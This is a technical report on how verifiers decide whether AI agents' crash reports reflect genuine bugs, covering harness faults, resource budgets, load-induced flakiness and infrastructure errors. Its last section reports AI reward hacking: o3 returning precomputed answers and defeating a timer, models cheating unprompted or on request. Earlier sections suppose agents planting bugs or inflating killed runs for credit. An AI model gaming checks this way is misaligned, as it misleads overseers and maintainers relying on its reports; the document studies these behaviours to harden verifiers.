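All of these schemes sort faults already known to be in the software. They have no category for an intermittent failure that isn't caused by a software fault, because an engineer who wants a service to recover has no reason to suspect the person who reported the crash. A verifier can use the schemes to predict how a genuine bug will behave when the verifier reruns the PoV, but it needs the location and conditions clauses to decide whether a reported bug is genuine.

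### Crashes on the borderline

A program may ask the operating system for memory, be refused, and crash because it uses the resulting null pointer without checking it. The location clause holds, because C's allocation function is documented to return a null pointer when it fails and the program ignores this. Whether the crash is a genuine bug then depends on the conditions clause. A database server is usually meant to keep running when memory is short, so its crash is a genuine bug. The developers of a small command-line tool may intend it to stop when it runs out of memory, in which case the crash is an untidy version of the intended behaviour.

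Linux rarely refuses small memory requests in its default configuration, because it lets programs reserve more memory than it has and kills a process if the memory runs out. A refusal therefore often means that someone set a limit on the process, and the auditor should find out who. If an input can cause the refusal by itself, for example through a size field that makes the program request a huge amount of memory, the attacker clause may hold as well.

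A race that appears only on a busy machine counts as genuine under the conditions clause if the target is meant to run on busy machines, as nearly all servers are. A missed deadline on a busy machine usually does not count under the same clause, because few programs are guaranteed to respond within a fixed time regardless of load.

Faults in the harness are harder to recognise than they sound. Lyu and colleagues describe an AI-written harness for libaom that uses a value from the fuzzed input to choose between two image formats, I420 and I444. I420 stores colour at a quarter of the resolution of brightness, while I444 stores both at full resolution. The harness always allocates memory for I420. When the input selects I444, libaom reads a full-sized colour plane, as the format label specifies, and runs past the end of the buffer. AddressSanitizer then reports a heap buffer overflow several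 calls deep inside the encoder.

The location clause decides this case only together with the conditions clause, because placing the mistake in the harness requires knowing that the caller must supply a buffer that matches the format. PromeFuzz, an earlier system that asks a language model to judge crashes from the stack trace and documentation summaries, classified the crash as a bug in libaom. The summaries it retrieved were correct but didn't include the rule about image layouts. FuzzingBrain-Bench excludes crashes located in the harness, but that wouldn't exclude this one either, because the crash site is in the library. The benchmark is less exposed to the problem because it supplies the harnesses and the model can't write its own.

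An agent might also insert a bug by editing the source code in its working copy, then submit an input that crashes the edited program. The location clause excludes that bug, provided that the verifier fixed the revision of the target beforehand and builds it from a separate copy. People who run tests also insert bugs. Theori reports that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge put an obfuscated backdoor into FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, for a practice round. Theori's engineers put one into the web server Tomcat that opens only if the hash of some data begins with a certain prefix. Those bugs count, because the people running the test had defined the altered program as the target before the search began.

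The difficult case is an agent that contributes faulty code to the official project and later reports the fault. The bug may then meet every part of the definition: it is in the published program, ordinary use triggers it, and attackers can exploit it. The maintainers need to fix it as urgently as any other bug. But the agent introduced the bug, so crediting the report would reward the agent for damaging the project. The verifier should forward the report but withhold credit. To do this, it must check who wrote the faulty code, because the crash doesn't show that.

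### Budgets for time and memory

Any server will fail if enough people send it enough requests, so exhaustion alone shows very little. DARPA's *Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity*, which describes the STAC programme, addresses a narrower problem, in which an adversary can efficiently construct an input that makes resource use grow faster than linearly. STAC developed tools to find such weaknesses, and its organisers needed a definition precise enough to score the tools.

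CyberPoint International's *Complexity and Side-Channel Adversarial Integrated Defects (CASCAID)* (2019) gives the definition that the programme used. CyberPoint built 16 Java applications for STAC with more than 50 vulnerabilities, and research teams tried to find them. For each application, a question stated an input budget B in bytes, a limit L on time, memory or disk space, and a required probability of success q. In symbols, a program is vulnerable if and only if there is an input x such that

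|x| < B and P(U(x) > L) ≥ q,

where |x| is the total number of bytes the adversary sends and U(x) is the amount of the resource that the program uses on a specified reference machine.

With a budget of 10,000 bytes, a memory limit of 1 GB and a required probability of 50%, the definition gives these results for some invented submissions:

| Submission | Bytes sent | Runs that exceed 1 GB | Vulnerability? |
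|---|---|---|---|
| Short file that declares an enormous table | 200 | 100% | Yes |
| Short file whose memory use varies from run to run | 200 | 80% | Yes |
| Another such file | 200 | 30% | No |
| A million ordinary requests | 1,000,000,000 | 100% | No |

The first and last rows are the standard hard cases: a small input that consumes huge memory, and exhaustion by sheer volume. The conditions clause decides both, but it doesn't specify a number, so the budget supplies one.

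A byte budget can rule out real defects that leak memory slowly. For example, a server that fails to release 1,000 bytes after each request will also exhaust 1 GB after a million requests. The verifier can check for such a leak by seeing whether memory use falls once the requests are finished. FuzzingBrain-Bench includes three challenges with unreleased memory and has a leak sanitizer among its detectors, so a model can demonstrate a leak without exhausting the machine's memory.

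BattleBoats, one of CyberPoint's applications, is a real example of the table's second row. Players fire cannon at each other's ships, and the program calculates where each shot lands by successive approximation. For some shots the method doesn't converge. A guard stops the calculation after 400 steps, and the results it keeps take up little memory. But each step also creates temporary numbers, and Java's garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs, usually can't keep up, so the program exceeds its memory limit in roughly 80% of attempts. Four of the seven teams that answered the question missed the vulnerability.

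A 3-of-3 rule would accept this bug only 51% of the time, and a 3-of-10 rule would accept it almost always. Under the STAC definition, whether the bug counts depends on q, the required probability of success. If q is 75%, one attempt is enough. If q is 95%, one attempt is not enough, but two independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 96%, so the bug still counts if the budget covers both.

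Setting q to 100% can cause a vulnerable program to be classed as benign. In Roulette, another of the applications, the size of a reply could reveal whether a forged message had decrypted properly, and an attacker could use this to read encrypted messages. CyberPoint produced a "benign" version by making the reply misleading in 0.8% of cases. The leak no longer qualified because the question required certain success within a limited number of operations. Someone who relied on those messages would not consider the program safe. If a verifier wants agents to look for intermittent bugs, q has to be well below 100%.

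An agent's report that a target exceeds a time limit is incomplete unless it specifies the reference machine and software. STAC used one model of small Intel computer with a specified operating system and version of Java. When the programme moved from Java 7 to Java 8, a vulnerability in a voting application called SimpleVote disappeared, because it had relied on slow decimal arithmetic in the older version. CyberPoint International wrote a slow replacement for that arithmetic to restore the vulnerability.

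The definition also has to specify who is affected. DARPA distinguishes standalone programs from servers. For a server, the attack has to push another user's request, specified in the question, over the time limit. A server that spends ten minutes on the attacker's request but serves everyone else promptly is not vulnerable in this sense. CyberPoint's first tests measured only the response to the attacker, but in its later tests an ordinary user sent requests during and after the attack.

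A budget defines what counts as a demonstration, but the designer can still be wrong about whether one exists. CyberPoint knew of an attack on SimpleVote that required eight submissions. It estimated that the attack would take 4,542 bytes, with 462 for logging in and 510 for each submission, and set the budget at 4,000 to make the attack impossible. The teams succeeded within the budget by keeping one encrypted connection open, so they didn't have to repeat the opening exchange for each submission. The program had therefore been vulnerable under the original definition from the start.

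### When maintainers disagree

A project's maintainers may have their own view of what it's meant to withstand. FuzzAgent reported an out-of-memory failure in libvpx, a video library. The maintainers closed the report because the video format permits frames of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. At the common 1.5 bytes per pixel, one uncompressed frame of that size takes about 6.4 GB. A program that supports the whole format has to be able to request that much memory, and it will fail on a machine that has less.

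Under the budget in the table above, a short file that declares such a frame would count as a vulnerability, but under the maintainers' policy it isn't a bug. The budget is a test of whether a stranger can exhaust a machine with little effort, while the policy concerns whether the library does what the format requires. A web service that decodes videos from strangers would still benefit from its own limit on frame size, and if it has none, the defect may be in the service.

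After hearing from maintainers, Lyu and colleagues withdrew six of the 108 reports that had passed their own review, including the libvpx report. In three of the six, including libvpx, the maintainers considered the behaviour expected under an unwritten rule. They accepted two others as weaknesses but considered them out of scope for the current release. The last was a mistake in the harness. The program does fail in the two out-of-scope cases, and applying the conditions clause to them requires choosing between the submitter's expectations and the maintainers'. A benchmark may reasonably choose differently from a project. Nine of the 77 challenges in FuzzingBrain-Bench come from excessive memory allocation, so a model can earn credit there for a type of failure that the libvpx maintainers declined to treat as a bug.

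### Whether intent matters

A verifier can refuse credit without knowing why an agent submitted a false claim. To earn the reward, the submitter must show that the location and conditions clauses hold.

The libaom crash shows why a verifier should be able to reject a report without proving bad faith. An AI system wrote a harness that caused the crash, then reported the crash as a bug in the library. This is a manufactured failure by the definition used here, but nothing suggests an attempt to mislead anyone. A verifier that had to prove bad faith would therefore have to accept the report.

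A finding of deception also requires that the agent had reason to believe the cause lay elsewhere and still presented the failure as a bug in the target. Good evidence would be a log showing that the agent removed the load it had added and saw the failures stop, followed by a report that omits this. The load alone is weak evidence, because agents start background processes for ordinary reasons, such as compiling the target.

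Collecting such evidence takes time. Theori published some of its system's logs. The logs from all its test runs came to more than a hundred gigabytes, and the team had not looked through them all.

How much proof of intent is needed depends on the stakes. Withholding a reward costs an honest submitter one payment. The audit penalty of nearly $10,000 in the earlier example would also fall on people who made an honest mistake in their harness, unless the auditors reserved it for deception. Publishing a claim that a particular model deceives its evaluators calls for the same caution. In training, intent hardly matters to the choice of reward. A developer who wants fewer manufactured failures should withhold the reward from accidental ones too.

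### Declaring the conditions in advance

One objection to this definition is that often nobody has written down what the software is "meant to withstand." Lyu and colleagues point out that some of the relevant information exists only in the maintainers' practice, where neither an agent nor a verifier can look it up. A verifier could then dismiss an inconvenient race condition by calling the test machine too busy, or accept a worthless timeout report by calling the same load normal.

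Whoever runs the verifier must declare the conditions before the search begins. For an intermittent bug, they should specify at least the target's revision and build, the machine, the input budget, the time and memory limits, the range of load, the attacker's access, and the failure rate a submission must reach. Credit then depends on whether the target fails under those conditions because of its own defect. The maintainers may still decline to fix it.

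This makes the decision predictable, though somewhat arbitrary. An agent may concentrate on failures just inside the declared limits that would disappear on a slightly larger machine. Lyu and colleagues suggest recording maintainers' past decisions, such as which input sizes they accept and which kinds of report they decline, and giving this record to the system that analyses crashes. That would bring the declared conditions closer to the real ones for established projects, but it won't help much when a project's maintainers have never had to make such decisions.

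The designer also can't work out from a declaration where to set the limits. CyberPoint had an attack on one of its encryption programs that took just under 62,000 operations, while published work described attacks on the same method that took only 300, under better conditions for measuring time. CyberPoint concluded that it had no way of knowing whether its own program could be attacked with fewer operations. Intermittent failures present a similar difficulty, because a designer can't choose a sensible range of load without knowing how much load makes a sound program fail.

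## Failures caused by scarce resources, timeouts and load

The load a correct program can tolerate depends on which resource runs short. Programs get processor time, memory, disk space and network capacity from the operating system, but developers rarely specify how much a program needs. A program that gets enough in some runs and too little in others will fail intermittently, even though its code and input stay the same.

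### Missed deadlines

Containers usually limit processor time with a quota. On Linux, a limit of 0.1 processors normally lets a program run for 10 milliseconds in every 100-millisecond period. Once the program uses up this time, the kernel suspends it until the next period.

Suppose a program needs 30 milliseconds of processor time to answer a request, and treats the request as failed after 200 milliseconds. With a whole processor, it finishes with 170 milliseconds to spare. With a tenth of a processor, allotted as 10 milliseconds in every 100-millisecond period, it needs the allowances of at least three periods. A request that arrives in the first 10 milliseconds of a period takes between 200 and 210 milliseconds, so it fails. A request that arrives in the last 10 milliseconds also fails, because the program can't use that period's full allowance and needs a fourth period, finishing after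 210 milliseconds. Requests at any other time succeed. If requests arrive at random moments and nothing else uses the allowance, 20% of them fail, and a 3-of-10 rule would accept this as a bug 32% of the time.

The kernel counts the periods in which it throttled a container and records how long the container was suspended, so a verifier can check these counters after each run. If the delay comes from a busy machine instead, the program waits its turn without using its quota, and the counters may stay at zero. The evidence is then an elapsed time far longer than the processor time the program used. Neither case usually produces a sanitizer report, because a late answer isn't a memory error.

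Running times can vary widely even without a quota. Berndt, Baltes and Bach (2024), in *Taming Timeout Flakiness*, repeatedly ran the tests of SAP HANA, a large commercial database, on unchanged code. One test took about a minute and a half on average, yet 15% of its runs hit its three-minute limit. A six-minute limit would have cut this to 4%, and eliminating the timeouts would have required a limit of 31 minutes. Under a rule that accepts a failure as a bug if it occurs in at least 3 of 10 runs, raising the limit from three minutes to six would lower the chance of accepting the timeout from 18% to 0.6%.

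### Refused allocations and killed processes

If a process has a memory limit, the operating system refuses any request above it. The program then typically stops with an error message or with a segmentation fault at an address near zero, which indicates an unchecked null pointer. Depending on its settings, AddressSanitizer either passes the null pointer to the program or stops the program and reports that memory ran out. A refused allocation can therefore produce a sanitizer report even though no memory violation has occurred.

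If the limit applies to a whole container, the kernel usually grants the memory request and kills a process later, when the container's memory is full. A process can't catch the kill signal, so the sanitizer can't print anything. The kernel logs which process it killed and how much memory the process held. The verifier needs that log entry to distinguish a memory kill from a timeout, because a verifier that enforces a time limit often sends the same signal.

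Out-of-memory kills are intermittent when peak memory use depends on timing. Suppose four threads each briefly need 150 MB in a container limited to 512 MB. Three can peak at once without exceeding the limit, but four need 600 MB, so the kernel kills the program only in runs where all four peaks coincide.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how a test system can make resource failures worse. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, as many as 6% of tasks failed with container errors. The system reserved exactly the recommended memory for each container and killed the container as soon as it used more, so a brief spike could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic recommends setting the kill threshold somewhat above the reserved amount.

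### Disk, network and thread timing

A full disk makes writes fail with a specific error that is easy to recognise in a log. A slow disk mostly causes missed deadlines, and it shows up as time the program spent waiting for reads and writes. Network trouble appears as a late reply, a dropped connection or a refusal. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, mentions verifiers that depended on external package registries with rate limits. The developers patched the verifiers because a registry's refusal is unrelated to the work under test.

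Error messages can also mislead readers about the shortage. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the cloud software OpenStack, quotes one failure with a clear message, "Resource temporarily unavailable". In another case, the message was that an IP address was already in use, but a developer attributed the failure to a slow virtual machine.

Scarce processor time also changes thread timing, which is why the ksmbd race causes a crash more often on a busy machine. The crash looks the same as on a quiet machine, and the sanitizer report describes a real error in the target.

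| Shortage | How the run tends to end | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Missed deadline | Throttling counter, or elapsed time far above processor time; usually no sanitizer report |
| Memory, request refused | Error message or crash on a null pointer | Fault at an address near zero; a limit on the process |
| Memory, process killed | Kill signal | Kernel log entry; no sanitizer report |
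| Disk | Failed write or missed deadline | "No space" error; long waits for the disk |
| Network | Failed or late request | Timeout, dropped connection or rate-limit reply |
| Processor time, in a program with a race | Whatever crash the race causes | Often a sanitizer report of the bad access, as well as the traces of throttling or load |

None of these traces identifies the cause by itself. A throttling counter, for example, shows that the kernel suspended the program, but the kernel may also have suspended it in the runs that passed. Sanitizers slow the target down and increase its memory use, sometimes several times over, so limits that suit the ordinary build can be too tight for the sanitizer build that the verifier runs.

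### How many flaky tests depend on resources

The most direct evidence comes from Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*. They ran the test suites of 52 open-source projects (30 in Java, 12 in Python and 10 in JavaScript) 300 times in each of several configurations. The baseline had 4 processors and 16 GiB of memory. Fifteen other configurations restricted processing power to 0.1 processors, memory to 0.5 GiB, the disk or network to very low speeds, or some combination. Twelve more resembled the machines that Amazon rents out. Each virtual machine ran only one container at a time so that the experiments wouldn't disturb one another.

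Silva and colleagues call a flaky test resource-affected if its failure rate under some restriction differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain, after correction for the many comparisons. The test must also pass at least once under that restriction, which excludes tests that can't run with so few resources. By this definition, 283 of the 608 flaky tests (46.5%) were resource-affected.

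Processor time mattered most. Restricting it alone exposed 109 resource-affected tests, while restricting memory alone exposed 64, of which 52 belonged to one Python project, setuptools. Disk and network restrictions had little effect on their own. The memory result may understate the problem in other projects, because some couldn't run their tests at all in 0.5 GiB.

For a verifier, the 46.5% figure means that changing only the machine can make many rarely failing tests fail often. It doesn't mean that scarce resources cause nearly half of the intermittent failures on an ordinary machine. Only 86 tests were flaky in the baseline configuration, and most of the 608 were flaky only in the other configurations, which also had many more runs. The projects came largely from earlier research on flaky tests, and a tenth of a processor is an extreme restriction.

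In most of the affected tests, failures rose by a factor of less than 25. Silva and colleagues consider these tests more dangerous than the strongly affected ones because developers are less likely to connect their failures with resources. Developers soon become suspicious when a test fails hundreds of times more often on a small machine.

### The sandbox test

One test in the study shows how this affects a k-of-n rule. It comes from delight-nashorn-sandbox, a Java library that runs JavaScript in isolation and stops scripts that use too much processor time or memory. The test runs a script in a sandbox with limits of 100 milliseconds of processor time and about 50 KB of memory. The script defines a function that returns 42, and the test then checks that the function exists.

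| Resources | Failures in 300 runs | Acceptance under a 3-of-10 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GiB | 2 | 0.003% |
| 4 processors, 0.5 GiB | 18 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 processors, 16 GiB | 80 | 52% |

Between the first row and the last, the failure rate rises by a factor of 40 and the acceptance probability by a factor of about 15,000, with no change in the code. The acceptance probability rises much more because acceptance requires three failures, so when failures are rare, the probability grows with roughly the cube of the failure rate. The first row's failure rate is uncertain because it is based on only two failures in 300 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. Even at that rate, the rule would accept the failure only about 0.14% of the time.

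Some of these machines are ordinary. In the configurations modelled on Amazon's, the same test failed up to 76 times in 300 runs, which would give it a 48% chance of acceptance.

The error messages would mislead an auditor because they reported abuse by a script that had done almost nothing. In 64 of the 80 failures on a tenth of a processor, the library raised an exception for "CPU abuse", and in 17 of the 18 failures with little memory it reported memory abuse. When Silva and colleagues raised the limit from 100 milliseconds to one second, the failure rates stayed largely the same. They attribute the failures to the resources that the Java application and the sandbox themselves need.

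An agent could report this as a defect in the library, which does reject a harmless script. Under the conditions clause, the report's validity depends on whether the library is meant to work on a tenth of a processor. If the verifier has declared a machine with four processors, the relevant failure rate is 2 in 300, and a report based on the 80 failures is about a different machine.

### Timeouts in a large system

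A study of timeouts at SAP by Berndt and colleagues supports the finding on a much larger program, with nearly a million test executions. In 100 repetitions on one revision, 49% of the tests were flaky, and timeouts accounted for about 70% of all flaky failures. After the team multiplied every time limit by ten, 17% of the tests were flaky in 100 repetitions. The 49% and 17% figures come from different revisions, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

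Some tests still timed out under the longer limits. In about half of these timeouts, the test ran for more than twice the new limit, and several tests on the same machine timed out at once. The software on that machine had stopped responding and couldn't interrupt the tests. The team suspected broken hardware.

A second study of SAP HANA, *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2024), found no correlation between flakiness and load on the test infrastructure in 1.5 million test results from twelve weeks of normal development. However, it measured load as the number of tests executed per hour on an infrastructure of about a thousand machines. If the scheduler spreads the work well, a busy hour needn't mean that any particular test is short of processor time. Fleet-wide load may therefore be a poor substitute for measurements of the individual run,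 and the result is little evidence about how tests behave in a container limited to a tenth of a processor.

The same study found that longer tests were flakier, with a correlation of 0.79 in an experiment that ran the tests repeatedly. This correlation is between averages for groups of tests, which hide the variation between individual tests and make the relationship look stronger. The result is still consistent with timeouts as a cause, since a longer test has more time for something to slow it down.

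Counting reports instead of failures makes timeouts look less important. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) classified 559 reports of repaired flaky tests in SAP HANA. Concurrency was the most common cause, at 23%, while timeouts made up 18% of the reports on system tests. This is compatible with the earlier 70%, because one badly chosen limit can produce hundreds of failures but only one report. The 70% figure is the better guide for a verifier, which deals with individual failures.

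### Infrastructure errors in agent benchmarks

A verifier for AI agents usually runs PoVs in the same kind of container that agent benchmarks use. After noticing that containers were being killed, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model under six resource configurations. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks when the system strictly enforced the recommended resource amounts, 2.1% when it allowed three times those amounts, and 0.5% when it set no cap.

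If a verifier counted such errors as crashes and they struck every run with equal probability, a 3-of-10 rule would accept a harmless input 1.7% of the time at the strict setting. An agent that submitted 50 harmless inputs would have a 58% chance of getting at least one false bug accepted. At three times the recommended resources, the chance per submission would fall to 0.1%. In practice, the errors concentrate on tasks that need a lot of memory, so the rule would accept harmless inputs to those tasks much more often than these averages, and most other harmless inputs less often.

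The agents' scores also rose by six percentage points between the strict setting and no cap. This matters less to a verifier than the error rates and is harder to interpret. Up to three times the recommended resources, the change in scores was within the noise, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agents began to succeed with approaches that need more resources. Scores also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores on another coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was used. Anthropic's statistical test makes chance unlikely to explain the whole six-point gap, but anyone comparing the bug counts of two agents run on different machines should expect similar differences.

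The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample resources, chose limits that no longer affected the results, and gave agents a flat eight hours per task. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. A verifier can calibrate its limits similarly, using inputs known to be harmless. However, if the time limit is very generous, each run that truly hangs occupies a machine until the limit expires.

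### Load as an honest way to find races

Forbidding agents to add load would take away a good method of finding concurrency bugs. Shaker, a tool for detecting flaky tests, creates load while the tests run so that they compete for resources. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) describes it as more effective and more efficient than plain reruns for flakiness caused by concurrency. Silva and colleagues set fixed limits on the container's resources instead of generating competing work, and recommend such restrictions as a cost-effective way to expose flaky tests.

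A tester needs 748 runs on the quiet machine for a 95% chance of seeing the ksmbd race cause a crash, but only 28 on the busy machine.

Load can make spurious failures more frequent, just as it does failures caused by real bugs. It raised the failure rate of the ksmbd race, a real bug, by a factor of 26. Restricting the sandbox test to a tenth of a processor raised its rate of spurious failures by a factor of 40. A verifier therefore can't tell the two kinds apart from the increase alone and needs other evidence. For the race, a sanitizer can report an access to freed memory and name the functions that accessed and freed it, while the sandbox test produces only an exception about a budget.

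An honest submitter therefore loses little by disclosing the load and giving the failure rate with and without it. A rule that rejects every submission that mentions load penalises this disclosure and doesn't affect submitters who keep quiet.

### Ignoring timeouts and kills

The bluntest remedy is to give no credit for the outcomes that scarce resources cause most often. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in an experiment on whether decoy code can waste bug-finding agents' effort. Its server runs each PoV in a fresh container with memory and time limits. The server credits segmentation faults, aborts and reports from three sanitizers, but not runs that only time out, are killed or report a memory leak.

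The rule is easy to apply, and an agent gains nothing by making the target slow. It also suits that experiment, in which the agents look for memory-safety defects. Applied to bug finding in general, it would discard many real bugs. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 new bugs found by fuzzing eleven widely used libraries with AI-written harnesses. Eight were buffer overflows. The other seven were four infinite loops, a timeout, a memory leak and an out-of-memory bug, and the server's rule would probably have rejected all seven. Developers had already fixed eleven of the 15, including the out-of-memory bug in the image library exiv2. The AI Cyber Challenge and FuzzingBrain-Bench count such failures because an attacker can deny service to other users with an input that makes a server hang or exhaust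 its memory.

Even in the two flakiest categories in the OSS-Fuzz data, 70% of the timeouts and 80% of the out-of-memory errors didn't count as flaky. A verifier that ignores both categories to avoid flaky failures therefore discards mostly stable ones.

Counting every crash also brings in false ones. Yang and colleagues recorded 43 of them alongside the 15 bugs. Some came from harnesses that failed to release memory or released it incorrectly, which can exhaust memory even when the library has no fault.

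Ignoring timeouts and kills excludes the simplest failures caused by scarce resources, but the server still credits those that the target's own error handling turns into ordinary crashes. A refused allocation can end in a segmentation fault, which earns credit. Some programs also contain a watchdog that aborts the process when an operation takes too long, and the server credits that abort too.

Most verifiers would do better to measure the resources the target consumed than how the run ended. Processor time is much less sensitive to load than elapsed time. If a run takes ten seconds but uses only 0.4 seconds of processor time, the target was mostly waiting. An infinite loop uses up any processor budget, even on an idle machine. If the kernel kills a target that holds 40 MB in a container with 512 MB, something else used most of the memory. Once the verifier measures consumption, it can apply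 a resource budget like STAC's.

This measure misses deadlocks, in which threads wait for one another forever and use almost no processor time. To catch deadlocks, the verifier can record what each thread is waiting for. If two threads each hold a lock the other needs, that is evidence of a defect at any level of load.

### Runs that count for neither side

A verifier can treat infrastructure errors separately from passes and failures. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes a test pipeline for coding agents that records an infrastructure error as a separate status alongside the pass or fail result. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, repeats any run interrupted by an infrastructure error with the same configuration, and applies this rule equally to every system it compares.

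Suppose that in ten runs of a PoV, two end with a sanitizer report, five are killed and three pass. A rule that accepts a bug report when at least three of ten runs fail would accept this one if kills count as failures (seven failures) but reject it if they count as passes (two failures). If kills have a separate status, the verifier has two failures in five valid runs and can repeat the other five before it decides.

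Repeating a run works when the interruptions are unrelated to the input, as they mostly are in a benchmark where a server drops a connection. In bug finding, however, an interruption may itself be the bug that the input triggers. If a PoV makes the target run out of memory every time, repeating the run will never produce a valid result, so after a few attempts the verifier should send the PoV to a separate check of resource use.

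Submitters can also exploit the discarding of runs. Suppose a PoV crashes in 10% of runs, so a 3-of-10 rule accepts it 7% of the time. If something in the submission causes four-fifths of the other runs to be killed, and the verifier discards those runs, crashes make up 36% of what remains and the chance of acceptance rises to about 75%. The verifier can prevent this by limiting how many runs it discards per submission and counting any killed runs beyond that limit as runs without a crash.

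## Evidence that agents fool checkers, and what it says about intermittent failures

No research paper appears to document an agent manufacturing an intermittent failure to get past a rerun rule. This absence is weak evidence that agents wouldn't do it, because few tests would have rewarded or recorded such a failure. FuzzingBrain-Bench gives no credit for a crash that occurs in only some of its three runs, and teams in the AI Cyber Challenge could submit only an input and a few build options. Apart from the RECEIPT study of faked web vulnerabilities, the main measurements of cheating come from ordinary programming tasks, where an agent can sometimes satisfy the verifier without doing the work.

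Some researchers tell a model to cheat, and their results mostly show the verifier's weaknesses. Others give the model an ordinary task and count how often it cheats anyway, which is better evidence of what a bug-finding agent might do.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured unprompted cheating in 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model worked in a sandbox on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. The prompt told it to complete the task and didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the answers, and fixed rules searched the log of commands and file accesses for shortcuts, such as fabricated intermediate results or changes to the scoring code. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags.

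The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but learned mostly from example answers, cheated in 0.6% of cases. The comparison suggests that training on a verifier's decisions encourages cheating, although the two models also differ in other parts of their training. All 13 models predate 2026, so the individual rates may not hold for current models.

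Thaman also gave the models harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter time and memory limits but the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model cheated more often on the harder versions. o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the two Claude models' rates rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither Claude increase was statistically significant on its own.

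METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports more flagrant cases involving o3. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. METR suggests o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there.

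In one of METR's examples, o3 was asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. It submitted code that returned an answer the scorer had already computed and kept the scorer from measuring the true running time, so the code seemed almost infinitely fast. A verifier that accepts timeouts as evidence of a bug also relies on a clock that the agent may be able to influence, although to fake a timeout the agent would have to make a sound program look slow rather than fast.

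Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR added various instructions to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. Designers therefore can't rely on telling an agent to submit only genuine bugs, at least with models like o3.

Tasks scored on speed seem particularly prone to cheating, and had the highest rates of it in Thaman's benchmark. The forum post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that on GSO, a benchmark in which models optimise existing software, an average of 30% of a model's solutions were hacks. The detector behind that figure combines several GPT-5 votes on each solution, so the result depends on how GPT-5 classifies hacks, although people checked hundreds of the detected cases while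 tuning the detector.

### Cheating on request

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models couldn't read the verifiers' code. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a language model judged 3,632 to be cheating. These came from 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. Zeng and colleagues checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found none wrongly flagged, though a sample of 49 still allows for an error rate of up to about 6%. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites an earlier release with the same number of attempts but only 331 tasks, so the true share may be somewhat below 22%.

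The 22% is the share of tasks on which at least one of three models succeeded in cheating when told to. It doesn't mean that agents cheat in 22% of their attempts.

Rajan's own audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real bugs in Python projects. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and part of the correct repair, and had to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a task as hackable only if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct repair on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

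The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan corrected it after finding that three tasks had passed only because the model submitted the correct repair. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see part of that repair beforehand, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct repair. Similarly, an agent that overloads a machine to fake a failure may expose a real race.

Rajan also examined patches from models that had not been told to cheat. Some patches came from public training data, where each was included because it passed the tests, and others came from leaderboards. Language models judged which patches were wrong.

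| What Rajan examined | Told to cheat? | Hackable or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, attacked by Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% of tasks |
| 112 tasks from DeepSWE, another repair benchmark, attacked by Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 8.0% of tasks |
| 873 patches from the SWE-smith training data | No | 6.9% of patches |
| 384 patches from the Open-SWE-Traces training data | No | 2.3% of patches |
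| 142 passing runs from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard | No | 2.8% of runs |
| 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard | No | 0.9% of patches |

An agent can produce a wrong patch that passes without cheating. Seven of the nine wrong patches from Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete repairs or broke something else, which are mistakes an honest programmer might make. A few patches in the SWE-smith data, however, were plainly tailored to the tests' inputs. The rate of deliberate cheating is therefore probably lower than the figures in the last four rows, although Rajan regards his counts as lower bounds because his checks could miss wrong patches.

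The two DeepSWE figures are also closer than they look, because one counts tasks and the other counts patches. The 12 wrong patches on the leaderboard were spread over eight of 103 tasks, or about 8%, which is about the same share as the deliberate attack affected. Although few of the patches were wrong, they affected that many tasks because there were about 13 passing patches per task.

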